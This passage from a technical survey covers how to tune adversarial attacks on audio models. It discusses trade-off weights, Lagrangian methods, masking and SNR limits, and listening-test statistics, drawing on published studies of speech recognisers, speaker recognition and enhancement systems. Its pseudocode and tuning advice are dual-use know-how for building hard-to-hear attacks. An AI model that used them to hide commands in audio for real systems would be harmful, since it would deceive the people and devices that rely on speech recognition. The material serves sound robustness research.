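In the one-variable example with cross-entropy, the search fails at c = 0.001 and 0.01, succeeds at 0.1, and then narrows the range. The eighth run, at c = 0.0409, gives δ = 0.102, which is within 2% of the smallest perturbation that works. The ninth run fails, so a program that returned only its last result would not return a successful perturbation. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library, keeps the smallest successful perturbation from all the runs.

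Binary search over the weight c assumes that if one value fails, all lower values would fail too. But a gradient attack may stop at a poor local minimum and fail with a weight that could have worked, and the search would then rule out every lower value.

The weight can also interact with the step size. In plain gradient descent, doubling c doubles the part of each step that comes from the attack loss. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) tried weights from 0.1 to 20 on one set of images and from 0.1 to 100 on another. It set the initial step size to 0.01/c and describes this adjustment as critical to success.

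The main drawback of searching for a weight is the computation it takes, because trying nine weights can mean running nine full attacks. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes that fixing the weight, c, makes the attack faster.

### Adjusting the limit or the weight during the attack

Qin and colleagues' two-stage attack begins with the shrinking peak limit from *Audio Adversarial Examples*, then adjusts the weight α on the masking penalty:

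```
Stage 1: find a small perturbation that works
δ = 0, peak limit ε = 2,000
repeat 1,000 times:
    take a step of size 100 against the sign of each slope
    clip every sample of δ to between −ε and ε
    every 10 steps, if the transcript matches the target:
        ε = 0.8 × the smaller of ε and the largest sample of δ

Stage 2: make it harder to hear
remove the peak limit, α = 0.05
repeat 4,000 times:
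    take a gradient step on (attack loss + α × masking penalty)
    every 20 steps, if the transcript matches:         α = 1.2 × α
    every 50 steps, if the transcript does not match:  α = 0.8 × α
```

In the first stage, each success lowers the limit by at least 1.9 dB, and ten successes reduce it from 2,000 to 215 or less. The limit never rises, so if it becomes too low, the attack may fail for the rest of the stage.

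The second stage can recover from a weight that is too high by lowering it. Qin and colleagues check for failure less often than for success, to give the attack loss time to fall again after the weight rises. Every 100 steps include five checks that can raise the weight and two that can lower it. The increases and decreases cancel when the transcript matches at about a third of the checks, so the weight tends to settle where most perturbations fail. The printed algorithm returns the final perturbation, but the reported success rate of 100% suggests that the program they ran saved the successful ones.

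Each increase in the weight helps here because Qin and colleagues use cross-entropy, and with that loss a higher weight gives a smaller perturbation until the attack fails. With the loss that stops at success, raising the weight from 1 to 50 in the one-variable example would change nothing.

The starting weight had to change even within this one paper. For attacks that also needed to survive simulated room echo, Qin and colleagues started α at 0.01, then restarted it at 0.00005 for a final stage that favoured robustness.

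### One loop instead of two stages

Ettenhofer and colleagues merged the two stages in 2023. Their program minimises the attack loss and the masking penalty together from the first step and limits δ throughout. They start the weight at 0.3, intending it to be low enough for the attack to succeed on any recording.

The program checks the transcript at every step and counts consecutive successes or failures. After enough consecutive successes, it multiplies the weight by 1.1. After 100 consecutive failures, it lowers the weight, but never below 0.3. The paper gives the required number of successes as 20 in its description of the method and 15 in its experimental settings.

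This rule depends less on luck than one that checks only every 20th or 50th step. It is also slower, because doubling the weight takes at least 120 steps even if every step succeeds, compared with 80 under Qin and colleagues' rule. If the transcript keeps switching between right and wrong, the counter keeps resetting and the weight may not change.

Ettenhofer and colleagues attacked an open-source recogniser with 50 recordings and four target sentences, running at least 5,000 steps each time. They compared the masking penalty with a penalty on the length of δ, and 25 colleagues and friends judged the results online.

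| | Length penalty | Masking penalty | Original recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target sentence | 94.5% | 95.5% | – |
| Average SNR | 22.74 dB | 7.06 dB | – |
| Listeners called a single clip clean | 14% | 36% | 82% |
| Listeners called it identical to the original | 0% | 44% | 90% |
| Listeners picked out the original from a pair | 80% | 80% | – |
| Average quality rank among four attacks (1 is best) | 2.58 | 1.18 | – |

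The paper's abstract lists SNR among the improvements, but the masking version's SNR was 15.7 dB lower. Listeners still preferred it, which fits the earlier evidence that a masking penalty can make the audio sound better while allowing more perturbation energy. The masking version was far from inaudible, since 80% of listeners correctly picked out the original. That is close to the 78% expected if 44% heard no difference and guessed, while the rest chose correctly.

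The experiment provides good evidence for masking but little for merging the stages, because it compares two penalties inside one loop and does not compare the loop with the two-stage method. It does show that an attack can succeed with the masking penalty present from the start, which Qin and colleagues had found difficult. The low initial weight and the limit on δ probably achieve much of what the first stage did in the two-stage method.

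When the loop also had to produce audio that withstood simulated room echo, only 76.5% of attacks reached the target, and listeners called 6% of the clips clean.

### Switching between two losses

A program can avoid the weight altogether by working on one loss at a time. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *RoVo*, do this to protect voices from cloning. Their system changes the internal values of a neural codec, and its identity loss measures how far the protected voice is from a chosen other speaker, according to a cloning system's speaker encoder. Their stated procedure is:

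```
if the identity loss is above its threshold:
    reduce the identity loss
else if the SNR is below its threshold:
    raise the SNR
else:
    stop
```

Because only one loss acts at each step, the losses' relative scales don't matter. Instead of a weight, the program needs two thresholds, which are easier to interpret because one sets how much protection is enough and the other how much noise is acceptable. If both thresholds can't be met together, the program can keep switching between the losses. In the one-variable example with steps of 0.03, δ rises to 0.12, falls to 0.09, and then alternates between the two values. Smaller steps would narrow this range.

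The formulas in Kim and colleagues' paper conflict with the procedure it describes. The update adds the gradient of the active loss, which raises the SNR as intended but also moves the protected voice away from the chosen speaker. The printed rule also stops when the SNR falls to its threshold, although a lower SNR means more noise. The pseudocode calculates the SNR from the codec's internal values, so this SNR does not directly measure noise in the sound. The paper gives no values for the thresholds.

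Their results are stronger for protection than for sound quality. An open-source speaker-verification model rejected 79% to 89% of the voices cloned from protected recordings, compared with 7% to 27% of those cloned from unprotected ones. But the protected recordings had an average NISQA-predicted quality of only 1.97 to 2.91 out of 5, compared with 4.53 for the codec alone. In a study with 100 listeners, about half said the protected voice sounded very or somewhat similar to the original speaker. Because the question was about the speaker's identity, the answers reveal little about whether the change was audible. Kim and colleagues did not compare switching with a weighted sum, so it is unknown how much switching contributed.

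### Estimating the weight with Lagrange multipliers

The rules of Qin's and Ettenhofer's groups change the weight by a fixed factor, however badly the attack fails. A Lagrangian method changes it according to the size of the failure. In the one-variable example, the minimum-distortion problem is to minimise δ² while keeping h = 1 − 10δ at or below zero. The method attaches a multiplier μ to that constraint:

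$$\min_\delta\; \delta^2 + \mu(1-10\delta), \qquad \mu \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \mu + s\,(1-10\delta)\right)$$

The first expression has its minimum at δ = 5μ. The second raises μ while the attack fails and lowers it once the attack succeeds by more than it needs to, and s controls how fast μ changes. This kind of method is called primal-dual because it updates both the perturbation (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual variable).

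With s = 0.01 and μ starting at zero, μ becomes 0.01, then 0.015, then 0.0175, and approaches 0.02. The perturbation approaches 0.1, the smallest that works. Since μ multiplies the attack constraint and λ multiplies the penalty, μ = 0.02 corresponds to λ = 1/0.02 = 50, the largest weight that works.

With s = 0.05, the method never converges. The multiplier jumps to 0.05, which gives a perturbation of 0.25, then falls to zero, and the cycle repeats.

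An *augmented* Lagrangian makes the cost of failing rise faster than in proportion to h, which helps with problems that aren't convex. Rony and colleagues use the function

$$A(h,\rho,\mu) = \begin{cases} \mu h + \mu\rho h^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}\rho^2 h^3 & h \ge 0 \\[4pt] \dfrac{\mu h}{1-\rho h} & h < 0 \end{cases}$$

where ρ controls how sharply it curves. The new multiplier comes from the slope of A at the current h. If μ and ρ are both 1, the slope is 3.5 when the attack fails with h = 1, and 0.44 when it succeeds with h = −0.5.

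They set h to the correct answer's lead over the strongest wrong answer, divided by the gap between the model's highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the model's scores by the same number leaves h unchanged, which removes one reason trade-off weights fail to transfer between models.

The textbook method solves the problem almost completely before each change of μ, which is slow. Their version, ALMA, updates the multiplier at every step:

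```
δ = 0, μ = 1, ρ = 1
repeat 1,000 times:
    measure h (negative once the attack succeeds)
    μ = 0.9 × μ + 0.1 × (slope of A at h)
    keep μ between 10⁻⁶ and 10¹²
    take a gradient step on (distortion + A)
    every 10 steps, if the attack has never succeeded
    and h has not fallen by at least 5%:
        ρ = 1.2 × ρ
return the successful perturbation with the least distortion
```

The factors 0.9 and 0.1 smooth the changes in μ. In an attack on one handwritten digit, μ kept spiking without this smoothing, and the final perturbation had a length of 2.13 instead of 1.71. For shorter runs of 100 steps, both factors are 0.5. The step size stays constant until the first success and then shrinks to a hundredth of its initial value by the end of the run.

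Rony and colleagues compared ALMA with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches over nine weights with up to 1,000 steps each. The table gives the median distortion on two collections of photographs, averaged over three models. CIEDE2000 measures visible colour difference, and LPIPS is the learned measure of image similarity.

| Distortion measure | CIFAR-10: search | CIFAR-10: ALMA | ImageNet: search | ImageNet: ALMA |
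|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of δ | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| CIEDE2000 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 1.39 | 0.63 |
| LPIPS × 100 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 2.07 | 1.13 |

ALMA gave less distortion than the weight search in five of the six cases, the exception being LPIPS on CIFAR-10. ALMA calculated 1,000 gradients per example, while the search needed between about 4,900 and 8,000. Both methods succeeded on nearly every image.

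These tests used only images. An audio attack could replace the distortion measure with a masking or loudness penalty. However, the hinge penalty is flat below the masking threshold, so no multiplier would make a perturbation quieter once it was below that threshold.

### When the optimisation goes wrong

Even with an acceptable weight, an optimiser can keep overshooting the solution. Suppose λ = 1 in the one-variable example and each step moves δ by 0.02 times the slope. The first step takes δ from zero to 0.2, twice the value needed for the attack to succeed. The attack loss is flat there, and the weak penalty shrinks δ by only 4% per step. δ falls to 0.104 at step 17 and 0.0999 at step 18, when the attack fails. The attack loss then has a slope again, and the next step raises δ to 0.296.

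The best result came at step 17. Stopping at step 18 returns a failure, and stopping at step 19 returns nearly three times the necessary distortion. *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (2022) therefore records both the first successful step of the Carlini–Wagner attack and the step that gave the best successful example. *Selective Masking Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2025) stores every successful version, and the Zero-Query attack stores a version whenever all the recognisers it uses transcribe the target.

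Other attacks stall at the start. A penalty on the squared length of δ has no slope at zero, so it cannot prevent the first step. A penalty on the length itself, which the Selective Masking attack uses, can prevent it because its slope is the same however small δ is. In the one-variable example, replacing λδ² with λδ makes the objective rise from the outset for any weight above 10, so the optimiser stays at zero. The Selective Masking attack starts from slight random noise, but this would not help if the weight were too high, because the penalty would push δ back towards zero.

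One term can also dominate the others. *DUAP* attacks several speaker-recognition models together and reports that differences in the scale and speed of their losses made the optimisation unstable. It modifies the loss to keep one model's gradient from overwhelming the rest. Attacks that use only the sign of the combined slope at each sample are particularly sensitive to such imbalances. If the attack loss has a slope of −3 at some sample and the weighted penalty has a slope of 2, the program takes a full step in favour of the attack. Raising the weight by 60% increases the penalty's slope to 3.2, so the program takes a full step in favour of the penalty, even though the two slopes are almost equal in size.

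Reducing the weight on the perceptual terms does not always strengthen a weak attack. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) alters features of speech and then uses a neural network to turn them back into sound. Removing its perceptual terms made the attack weaker as well as more audible, since both the recogniser's word error rate and the speech quality fell. The paper suggests that these terms steer the changes towards speech-like sounds that the network can reproduce. Perturbations added directly to a waveform do not pass through such a network, so they may not benefit in the same way.

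## Using several limits at once

Each distortion measure misses changes that another detects, so many attacks combine two or more. When an attack uses several limits, one may have no effect because another is stricter, two may together rule out every successful perturbation, and enforcing one may violate another.

### Which limit decides the result

The two-sample toy clip from the first section starts with a score of 1, and an attack succeeds if it brings the score to 0 or below. Suppose we limit the length of δ and, separately, the change in the second sample, as if that sample fell in a quiet moment with a low masking threshold.

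| Length limit | Limit on the second sample | Best permitted δ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.20 | (−0.126, −0.168) | −0.05 |
| 0.21 | 0.10 | (−0.185, −0.100) | 0.05 (fails) |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | (−0.229, −0.100) | −0.09 |

A limit *binds* if relaxing it would let the attack do better. With a length limit of 0.21 and a limit of 0.20 on the second sample, only the length limit binds, and removing the other would change nothing. If the limit on the second sample is 0.10 instead, both bind and the attack fails, although it would succeed under either limit alone.

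A zero perturbation satisfies every limit on audibility, so some perturbation is always permitted, though possibly none that fools the model. In the toy case, arithmetic proves that none does. With a neural network, a failed attack may only mean that the search stopped too early. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, found that the default step limits in a standard package for testing image classifiers usually ended the search prematurely. Their solver reports how far the result violates each constraint and how close it is to a point where no small change would help. A tester can then tell whether the search has settled, though it may have settled on a local optimum.

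When a perceptual penalty is combined with a hard limit, the trade-off weight determines which of them constrains the perturbation. In the attack by Ettenhofer and colleagues, the weight starts low, so an SNR-derived cap on δ may be the only constraint at first. If the weight later rises enough to shrink the perturbation below the cap, the cap has no further effect. In *DUAP*, the weight was so low that the peak limit was nearly the only constraint.

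### When a limit is redundant

A limit is redundant if the others already guarantee it. For example, a 1 LU limit on the change in ungated loudness adds nothing to a K-weighted SNR floor of 20 dB. In *TransferBreaker*, where the perturbations had about 1/500 of the speech's energy, noise unrelated to the speech would change the loudness by less than 0.01 LU. A minimum PESQ of 4.0 would still have constrained the perturbations.

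A limit can be redundant for one recording but not for another. A peak limit of 0.01 also keeps the perturbation's RMS at or below 0.01. For speech with an RMS of 0.1, this guarantees an SNR of at least 20 dB, so a 20 dB floor is redundant. For speech with an RMS of 0.03, the peak limit guarantees only 9.5 dB, so the floor may restrict the perturbation further.

An SNR floor controls the peak much less tightly than it controls the SNR. Xie and colleagues found that the SNR of their finished perturbations varied by only 0.02 dB around its average, while the peak averaged 0.034 with a standard deviation of 0.011.

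Masking thresholds and an SNR floor do not replace each other either. Under the masking formulas of Qin and colleagues, a perturbation that reached the threshold in every bin around an 80 dB masker at 1,000 Hz would have roughly as much energy as the masker. The SNR there would be about 0 dB, so a 20 dB floor would be much stricter than the thresholds. In a pause, the thresholds are usually the stricter limit.

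### How enforcing one limit breaks another

Suppose a clip has two samples, x = (0.9, 0.3). The average of two samples can represent a low frequency, and half their difference can represent a high frequency. A masking model limits the perturbation's average to 0.2 and its half-difference to 0.02.

The perturbation δ = (0.2, 0.2) meets both masking limits, but x + δ is (1.1, 0.5), and a sound file cannot hold a sample above 1. Clipping that sample changes δ to (0.1, 0.2), whose half-difference is 0.05, or 8 dB over its limit. Clipping made the perturbation smaller but moved some of its energy to a frequency where the original audio cannot mask it.

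*Alternating projections* enforce the limits in turn until the violations are negligible:

| Step | δ | Half-difference (limit 0.02) | Largest sample of x + δ (limit 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.200, 0.200) | 0.000 | 1.100 |
| Clip to the file's range | (0.100, 0.200) | 0.050 | 1.000 |
| Enforce the masking limits | (0.130, 0.170) | 0.020 | 1.030 |
| Clip to the file's range | (0.100, 0.170) | 0.035 | 1.000 |
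| Enforce the masking limits | (0.115, 0.155) | 0.020 | 1.015 |
| After many rounds | (0.100, 0.140) | 0.020 | 1.000 |

This method converges if each limit defines a convex set, the sets share at least one point, and each step moves δ to the nearest point in one of the sets. Limits on peak, energy and sample range define convex sets, as do fixed masking thresholds, and all of these sets contain δ = 0.

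A quicker remedy is to shrink the whole perturbation until it satisfies every limit. Halving the original δ gives (0.1, 0.1), which is permitted but has an average of 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the alternating method. Shrinking cannot break any of these convex limits, but it can break a loudness-change limit. If the perturbation is as loud as the speech and has a correlation of −0.5 with it, adding the full perturbation leaves the loudness unchanged, but adding half of it makes the recording 1.25 LU quieter.

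Any later processing can also undo a limit. Hussain and colleagues clip δ to a peak limit, add it to the soundtrack, and then normalise the sum to fit the file's range. If the peak limit is 0.3 and the sum reaches 1.3, the program divides every sample by 1.3. A sample that was originally 1 and had a perturbation of −0.3 then ends up at 0.54, a change of 0.46, which is well over the limit.

Rescaling a perturbation to an exact SNR is risky for the same reason. If a masking projection leaves the SNR at 30 dB and the program then amplifies δ to reach 20 dB, every frequency component rises by 10 dB. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues clip the waveform after setting the SNR, which is safe for their SNR floor but would not be for a masking threshold.

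### Finding a permitted perturbation without wasting the budget

Enforcing each limit once, in sequence, can make the perturbation smaller than the limits require. Suppose the length limit is 0.1, the file's range allows the first sample to rise by only 0.05, and a gradient step has produced δ = (0.2, 0.1). Shrinking δ to the length limit and then clipping the first sample gives (0.05, 0.045), which is 3.5 dB below the length limit. The permitted point nearest to δ is (0.05, 0.087), which changes the second sample by nearly twice as much.

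Liang and colleagues recommend clipping to the range before shrinking to the length limit, which always gives a permitted result. Here it gives (0.045, 0.089), which uses the full length but is still not the nearest point. *Mind the box* (2021) studied how separate projections weaken attacks on image classifiers when the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes. Projecting exactly onto the budget and the pixel range together strengthened the attacks in almost all cases, and took about as much computation as sorting the pixels. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses a joint projection for a similar budget with a further cap, including in an attack whose budget changes as it runs.

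Changing the variable being optimised can also remove the need to enforce a limit separately. Abdoli and colleagues optimise an unbounded number for each sample and pass it through a function whose output always lies in the valid range. The optimiser then has to handle only the other limits.

Some limits have no projection formula. When Schwarzer and colleagues simulated playback in a room, the masking thresholds applied to the perturbation after the room's echo had altered it, so they could not simply clip each frequency bin. One of their solutions was to add up the violations,

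$$V(\delta) = \sum_{t,k} \max\left(D_r(t,k) - \theta(t,k) + 1,\; 0\right)$$

where D_r is the perturbation's level after the echo, and reduce V by gradient descent until every bin met its threshold. The extra 1 dB is a safety margin, so that the search ends inside the limit instead of just outside it. The same approach could handle several kinds of limit by adding a term for each. It can be slow, though, and one attack had still not met its limits after three hours. Schwarzer and colleagues counted it as having no effect.

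They also tightened the thresholds as the simulated playback attacks progressed, so a perturbation that succeeded early might break the final limits. They therefore kept the last perturbation from these runs, though in the ordinary attacks they kept the most damaging one. A final check should likewise measure the finished file against the final limits, after any clipping, normalisation or rounding.

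### A study that varied two limits

In September 2025, Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann published the most detailed measurements of two limits used together, in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* They attacked speech enhancement systems, which remove background noise from recordings, and tried to make the cleaned speech contain a different sentence.

The experiment used 100 random pairs of recordings of similar length from a standard test collection. Each pair had a noisy recording to attack and a clean recording of the speech the attacker wanted as output. The attack loss was the squared difference between the spectrograms of the enhanced output and the clean recording.

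They built three kinds of enhancement system around the same type of neural network. *Direct mapping* predicts the clean spectrogram. A *complex mask* multiplies each bin of the noisy spectrogram by a predicted factor. A *diffusion model* starts with the noisy recording plus random noise and removes the noise over 25 steps.

The attack ran for 150 steps with full access to the model. Each step scaled the gradient by the headroom under the masking thresholds, as in Schönherr's 2018 attack, and then shrank the perturbation if its length exceeded the budget ε. The budget was a hard limit, but the masking tolerance only slowed or stopped growth in each bin. The table gives the averages for direct mapping. WER compares the output with the attacker's sentence, so a low WER means the attack succeeded. POLQA and SNR compare the attacked input with the unattacked noisy recording.

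| Masking tolerance | Budget ε | WER of the output | POLQA of the input | SNR of the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | No budget | 0.02 | 1.34 | −2.9 dB |
| No masking | 10 | 0.15 | 2.72 | 8.2 dB |
| 40 dB | 10 | 0.20 | 2.98 | 10.0 dB |
| 20 dB | 10 | 0.20 | 3.19 | 12.9 dB |
| 10 dB | 10 | 0.49 | 3.05 | 12.1 dB |
| 0 dB | 10 | 1.37 | 2.55 | 7.9 dB |
| 20 dB | 3 | 1.17 | 4.59 | 32.5 dB |
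| 20 dB | 6 | 0.45 | 4.03 | 21.2 dB |
| 20 dB | 15 | 0.17 | 2.26 | 5.6 dB |
| 20 dB | 20 | 0.19 | 1.84 | 0.5 dB |
| 20 dB | No budget | 0.23 | 2.40 | 7.7 dB |

With the tolerance at 20 dB, raising the budget from 3 to 10 cut the WER from 1.17 to 0.20, but the SNR also fell from 32.5 to 12.9 dB. Raising it further made the POLQA score much worse and barely improved the WER. No tested setting had both an average WER of 0.20 or less and an average POLQA score of 4 or more.

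Small differences in average WER mean little here. At a tolerance of 20 dB and a budget of 10, the standard deviation was 1.02 around an average of 0.20. A single transcript with a WER of 10 among 100 pairs would produce a standard deviation about that large and account for half of the average.

Lowering the budget worked better than tightening the tolerance. A budget of 6 with a 20 dB tolerance and a budget of 10 with a 10 dB tolerance gave similar WERs (0.45 and 0.49), but the smaller budget gave a much better POLQA score (4.03 against 3.05). The study has no results without masking for budgets below 10, so it is unclear whether masking improved on a smaller budget alone.

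### Why a stricter tolerance made the input worse

At a budget of 10, tightening the tolerance from 20 to 0 dB weakened the attack, as expected. But it also lowered the input's POLQA score from 3.19 to 2.55 and its SNR from 12.9 to 7.9 dB.

The paper's text repeats the table's values for the 20 dB tolerance and gives a WER of 1.37 at 0 dB, which matches the row with the lower POLQA score. The reversal is therefore not due to misordered rows in the table. The complex-mask system shows the same reversal, with POLQA falling from 3.14 to 2.58 and SNR from 12.9 to 8.5 dB. Makarov and colleagues say only that the input measures stay in a "narrow band" as the tolerance changes, and do not explain the drop.

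A likely explanation is the scale on which they measured the budget. Their software came from the diffusion system described in *Speech Enhancement and Dereverberation with Diffusion-based Generative Models* (2022), which compresses the spectrogram's amplitudes before processing them. If the compression takes the square root of each amplitude, doubling the compressed perturbation quadruples its real amplitude, which lowers the SNR by 12 dB. Without compression, doubling the perturbation would lower the SNR by 6 dB. The measured SNR fell by 11.3 dB when the budget doubled from 3 to 6, and by 12.4 dB when it doubled from 10 to 20.

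On a square-root scale, concentrating the perturbation in fewer bins increases its real energy. A budget of 10 allows a compressed amplitude of 1 in each of 100 bins, for a total real energy of 100. It also allows a compressed amplitude of 2 in each of 25 bins, where the real amplitude is 4. The total real energy is then 400, which lowers the SNR by 6 dB. A strict tolerance probably leaves headroom in fewer bins, and using about a third as many would account for the observed drop of 5 dB.

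That could explain the lower SNR, but a well-hidden perturbation could still have scored well on POLQA, so some of the added energy was evidently not well hidden. In Schönherr's earlier experiments, headroom scaling also left an excess over the thresholds, even at zero tolerance. Makarov and colleagues did not report this excess, so this part of the explanation is untested.

The compressed scale may also explain why, at a 20 dB tolerance, the perturbation had less energy with no budget (7.7 dB SNR) than with a budget of 20 (0.5 dB SNR). Without the budget, the perturbation may have spread over many more bins, making it longer on the compressed scale even though it had less real energy.

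### The diffusion model's resistance

The diffusion model was harder to attack than direct mapping under every setting tested on both. With a tolerance of 20 dB and a budget of 10, its WER against the attacker's sentence was 0.80, compared with 0.20 for direct mapping. The attack also degraded the diffusion model's input more, with a POLQA score of 2.80 against 3.19 and an SNR of 7.9 dB against 12.9 dB. With neither limit, the diffusion model's WER was still 0.47, although the perturbation had about 12 times as much energy as the noisy recording.

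Randomness explains part of this resistance. A diffusion model draws new random noise each time it runs, so a perturbation that works in one run may fail in the next. When Makarov and colleagues fixed the noise throughout an attack without limits, the WER fell from 0.47 to 0.27, which is still far above the 0.02 for direct mapping.

Models were harder to attack when they used more denoising steps. In attacks without limits, the WER was 0.22 with 15 steps and 0.57 with 35. Models trained with less random noise were also harder to attack, with a WER of 0.69 at a maximum noise level of 0.3 and 0.28 at 0.7.

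These results don't show how well the model would withstand an attack designed for it. An attacker could average the gradient over several random runs before each step, which would favour perturbations that work for many noise patterns. The attack Makarov and colleagues describe does not do this.

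## Do the measures agree with listeners?

A distortion measure predicts what people will hear, and only a listening test can check that prediction. Researchers use several kinds of listening test, and a good result in one may provide little evidence for a claim that another was designed to check.

### Which claim each test supports

In an ABX test, like the one Schwarzer and colleagues ran on their denoiser attacks, a participant says whether a third clip, X, repeats the original or the altered version. Guessing is right half the time. An ABX test is the most direct test of inaudibility because the answer doesn't depend on what the participant regards as noise or good quality.

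A same-or-different test plays two clips and asks whether they are identical. Some people answer "different" whenever they are unsure, so the test needs control pairs that really are identical. Suppose people call a fraction r of the adversarial pairs different, and a fraction f of the control pairs. If they either hear the difference or answer as they would for a control pair, the fraction of pairs in which they heard it is

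$$h = \frac{r-f}{1-f}$$

If a fraction c of ABX answers are correct, the same reasoning gives h = 2c − 1. The result can depend heavily on the task. Qin and colleagues' results imply that people heard the difference in 11% of pairs when asked whether two clips were identical, but in 32% when asked to identify the original.

Quality ratings measure how bad a difference is. In a MUSHRA test (multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor), participants compare several versions of a clip with the original and rate each from 0 to 100. The versions include an unlabelled copy of the original and a deliberately poor version, the anchor, and researchers can exclude anyone who fails to recognise them. Schönherr and colleagues used this test to evaluate their masking attack. *Dompteur* (2021) used it to show that a modified speech recogniser forced attackers to make their perturbations audible.

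A rating clearly below that of the hidden original shows that listeners heard a difference. Equal ratings are weaker evidence that they heard none, because a listener may notice a difference and not mind it. Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, point out that MUSHRA was designed for intermediate quality and that other tests exist for small impairments. The ITU's procedure for small impairments is BS.1116.

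Ratings of single clips support only a claim that the audio sounds natural. *EveGuard* (2024) perturbs speech to defeat eavesdroppers who reconstruct it from vibrations. Twenty-four volunteers, who did not know that any of the audio was perturbed, rated the perturbed speech 4.59 out of 5 for naturalness on average and the originals 4.69. The same volunteers might still have scored 100% in an ABX test, because a change such as a slightly brighter voice can sound natural and still be easy to tell from the original.

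Some listening tests compare one attack with another. *Beyond $L_p$ clipping* (2021) asked people which of two clips was noisier, one made with its own attack and the other with Carlini and Wagner's, and included identical pairs as controls. Such a test can show that one attack sounds less noisy than another, but not that either is inaudible.

Attackers who hide a command may care mainly that nobody can make out the words. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), 25 people heard each of six clips three times. After the first hearing, they said whether they had noticed anything abnormal. They then learned that the clip contained a voice, and after the third hearing they tried to pick the hidden phrase from a list of eight. For each of five clips, only one or two people picked correctly, compared with about three expected from guessing. The phrases were well hidden,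 but listeners can still clearly hear noise when they can't make out any words in it.

### What 16 trials can show

Suppose one listener does 16 ABX trials. If the listener is guessing, the probability of getting at least 12 right is

$$P(X\ge 12) = \sum_{k=12}^{16}\binom{16}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{16} = \frac{1820+560+120+16+1}{65{,}536} = 0.038$$

That is below the conventional limit of 0.05, so 12 correct answers count as evidence that the listener hears a difference. Eleven do not, because a guesser gets 11 or more right about 10.5% of the time.

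Now suppose the listener's true rate is 65%, which corresponds to hearing the difference in 30% of trials and guessing in the rest. The probability of reaching 12 is

$$\sum_{k=12}^{16}\binom{16}{k}\,0.65^k\,0.35^{16-k} = 0.29$$

The test therefore misses this listener 71% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting such a listener would require about 70 trials.

A null result from a 16-trial listening test is weak evidence that a perturbation is inaudible. A score of 8 out of 16 is what guessing would produce on average, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 75%. A listener with a true rate of 75% hears the difference in half the trials and guesses in the rest.

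Pooling listeners gives more trials but can hide one who hears the difference. Suppose 20 people do 16 trials each, and 19 are guessing while one hears the difference every time. The expected average is only 52.5%, which would usually not differ significantly from guessing even with 320 trials. Yet a guesser has a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting all 16 right. Testing each listener separately requires a higher passing score, because if all 20 are guessing, there is a 54% chance that at least one gets 12 or more right. Requiring at least 14 lowers the chance that anyone passes by guessing to about 4%.

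The calculation also assumes independent answers, which is wrong when everyone hears the same few clips, as in Schwarzer and colleagues' test.

### Vadillo and Santana's test of a peak limit

Vadillo and Santana attacked a small spoken-command recogniser with universal perturbations, each meant to work on any recording of one command. The perturbations averaged between −40 and −48 dB on Carlini and Wagner's peak measure for every class of recording except silence. Earlier work on speech had treated anything below −32 dB as acceptable.

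Eighteen people then did six ABX trials each. Six of them heard quiet recordings, six heard medium ones and six heard loud ones.

| Recordings | Correct answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 35 of 36 (97.2%) | 85% to 99% |
| Medium | 33 of 36 (91.7%) | 78% to 98% |
| Loud | 20 of 36 (55.6%) | 38% to 72% |

The perturbations were plainly audible in the quiet and medium recordings. The same people still understood the words well, misidentifying 4 of 106 adversarial commands and 9 of 110 clean ones in a separate task. When they rated how artificial each clip sounded, 86.9% of the quiet adversarial clips received one of the two worst ratings, compared with 14.7% of the quiet clean clips.

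For the loud recordings, Vadillo and Santana conclude that the adversarial clips were not distinguishable from the originals. Their interval doesn't support that firm a conclusion. A true rate of 72% would mean people heard the difference in 44% of trials, and a test with 36 trials fails to detect a true rate of 65% about half the time.

The peak measure failed because a recording's largest sample lies in the spoken word, while the perturbation is easiest to hear before and after the word. Vadillo and Santana therefore propose measuring the word and the rest of the recording separately, using average amplitude as well as the peak. They define the word as the continuous stretch that contains about 95% of the energy. Outside that stretch, the perturbation's average level was above −32 dB relative to the background in most recordings, and above −20 dB in about half.

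Their demonstration page, *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, gives both values for several clips. One clip measures −30 dB by the usual method and −13 dB by theirs, while another measures −35 dB and −8 dB. The second clip's perturbation is therefore smaller than the first's by the usual method but larger by theirs.

The experiment is good evidence against −32 dB as a threshold for inaudibility. It is less informative about whether the peak measure can rank clips, because Vadillo and Santana didn't compare the measure with listeners' answers clip by clip. They also didn't test whether their own measure predicts the answers better. The peak measure does reflect the higher relative level of a fixed-size perturbation in a quiet recording. The results also concern universal perturbations, which need more energy than those made for individual recordings. Vadillo and Santana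 chose universal perturbations because the individual ones had seemed to them undoubtedly imperceptible.

### One measure, several kinds of change

*Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023), a study of attacks on speaker recognition, compared measures across three kinds of perturbation, which it calls carriers: Gaussian noise, environmental sounds such as wind or traffic, and altered versions of the speech itself. The researchers added these to 30 recordings, making 90 clips, and set their strength by the signal-to-carrier ratio, which is the SNR with the carrier as the noise. Thirty students then rated each clip against its original on a scale from 1 to 7.

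The ratings rose steadily with the ratio only when the carrier was noise. With the other two carriers, some clips at 10 to 15 dB scored better than clips at 15 to 20 dB. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with the ratings. For a good measure of distance, the correlation should be close to −1, because a larger distance should mean a lower rating. For the other measures, it should be close to 1.

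| Measure | Noise | Environmental sounds | Altered speech | All clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of δ | −0.93 | −0.28 | −0.10 | −0.37 |
| Largest sample of δ | −0.92 | −0.48 | −0.01 | −0.46 |
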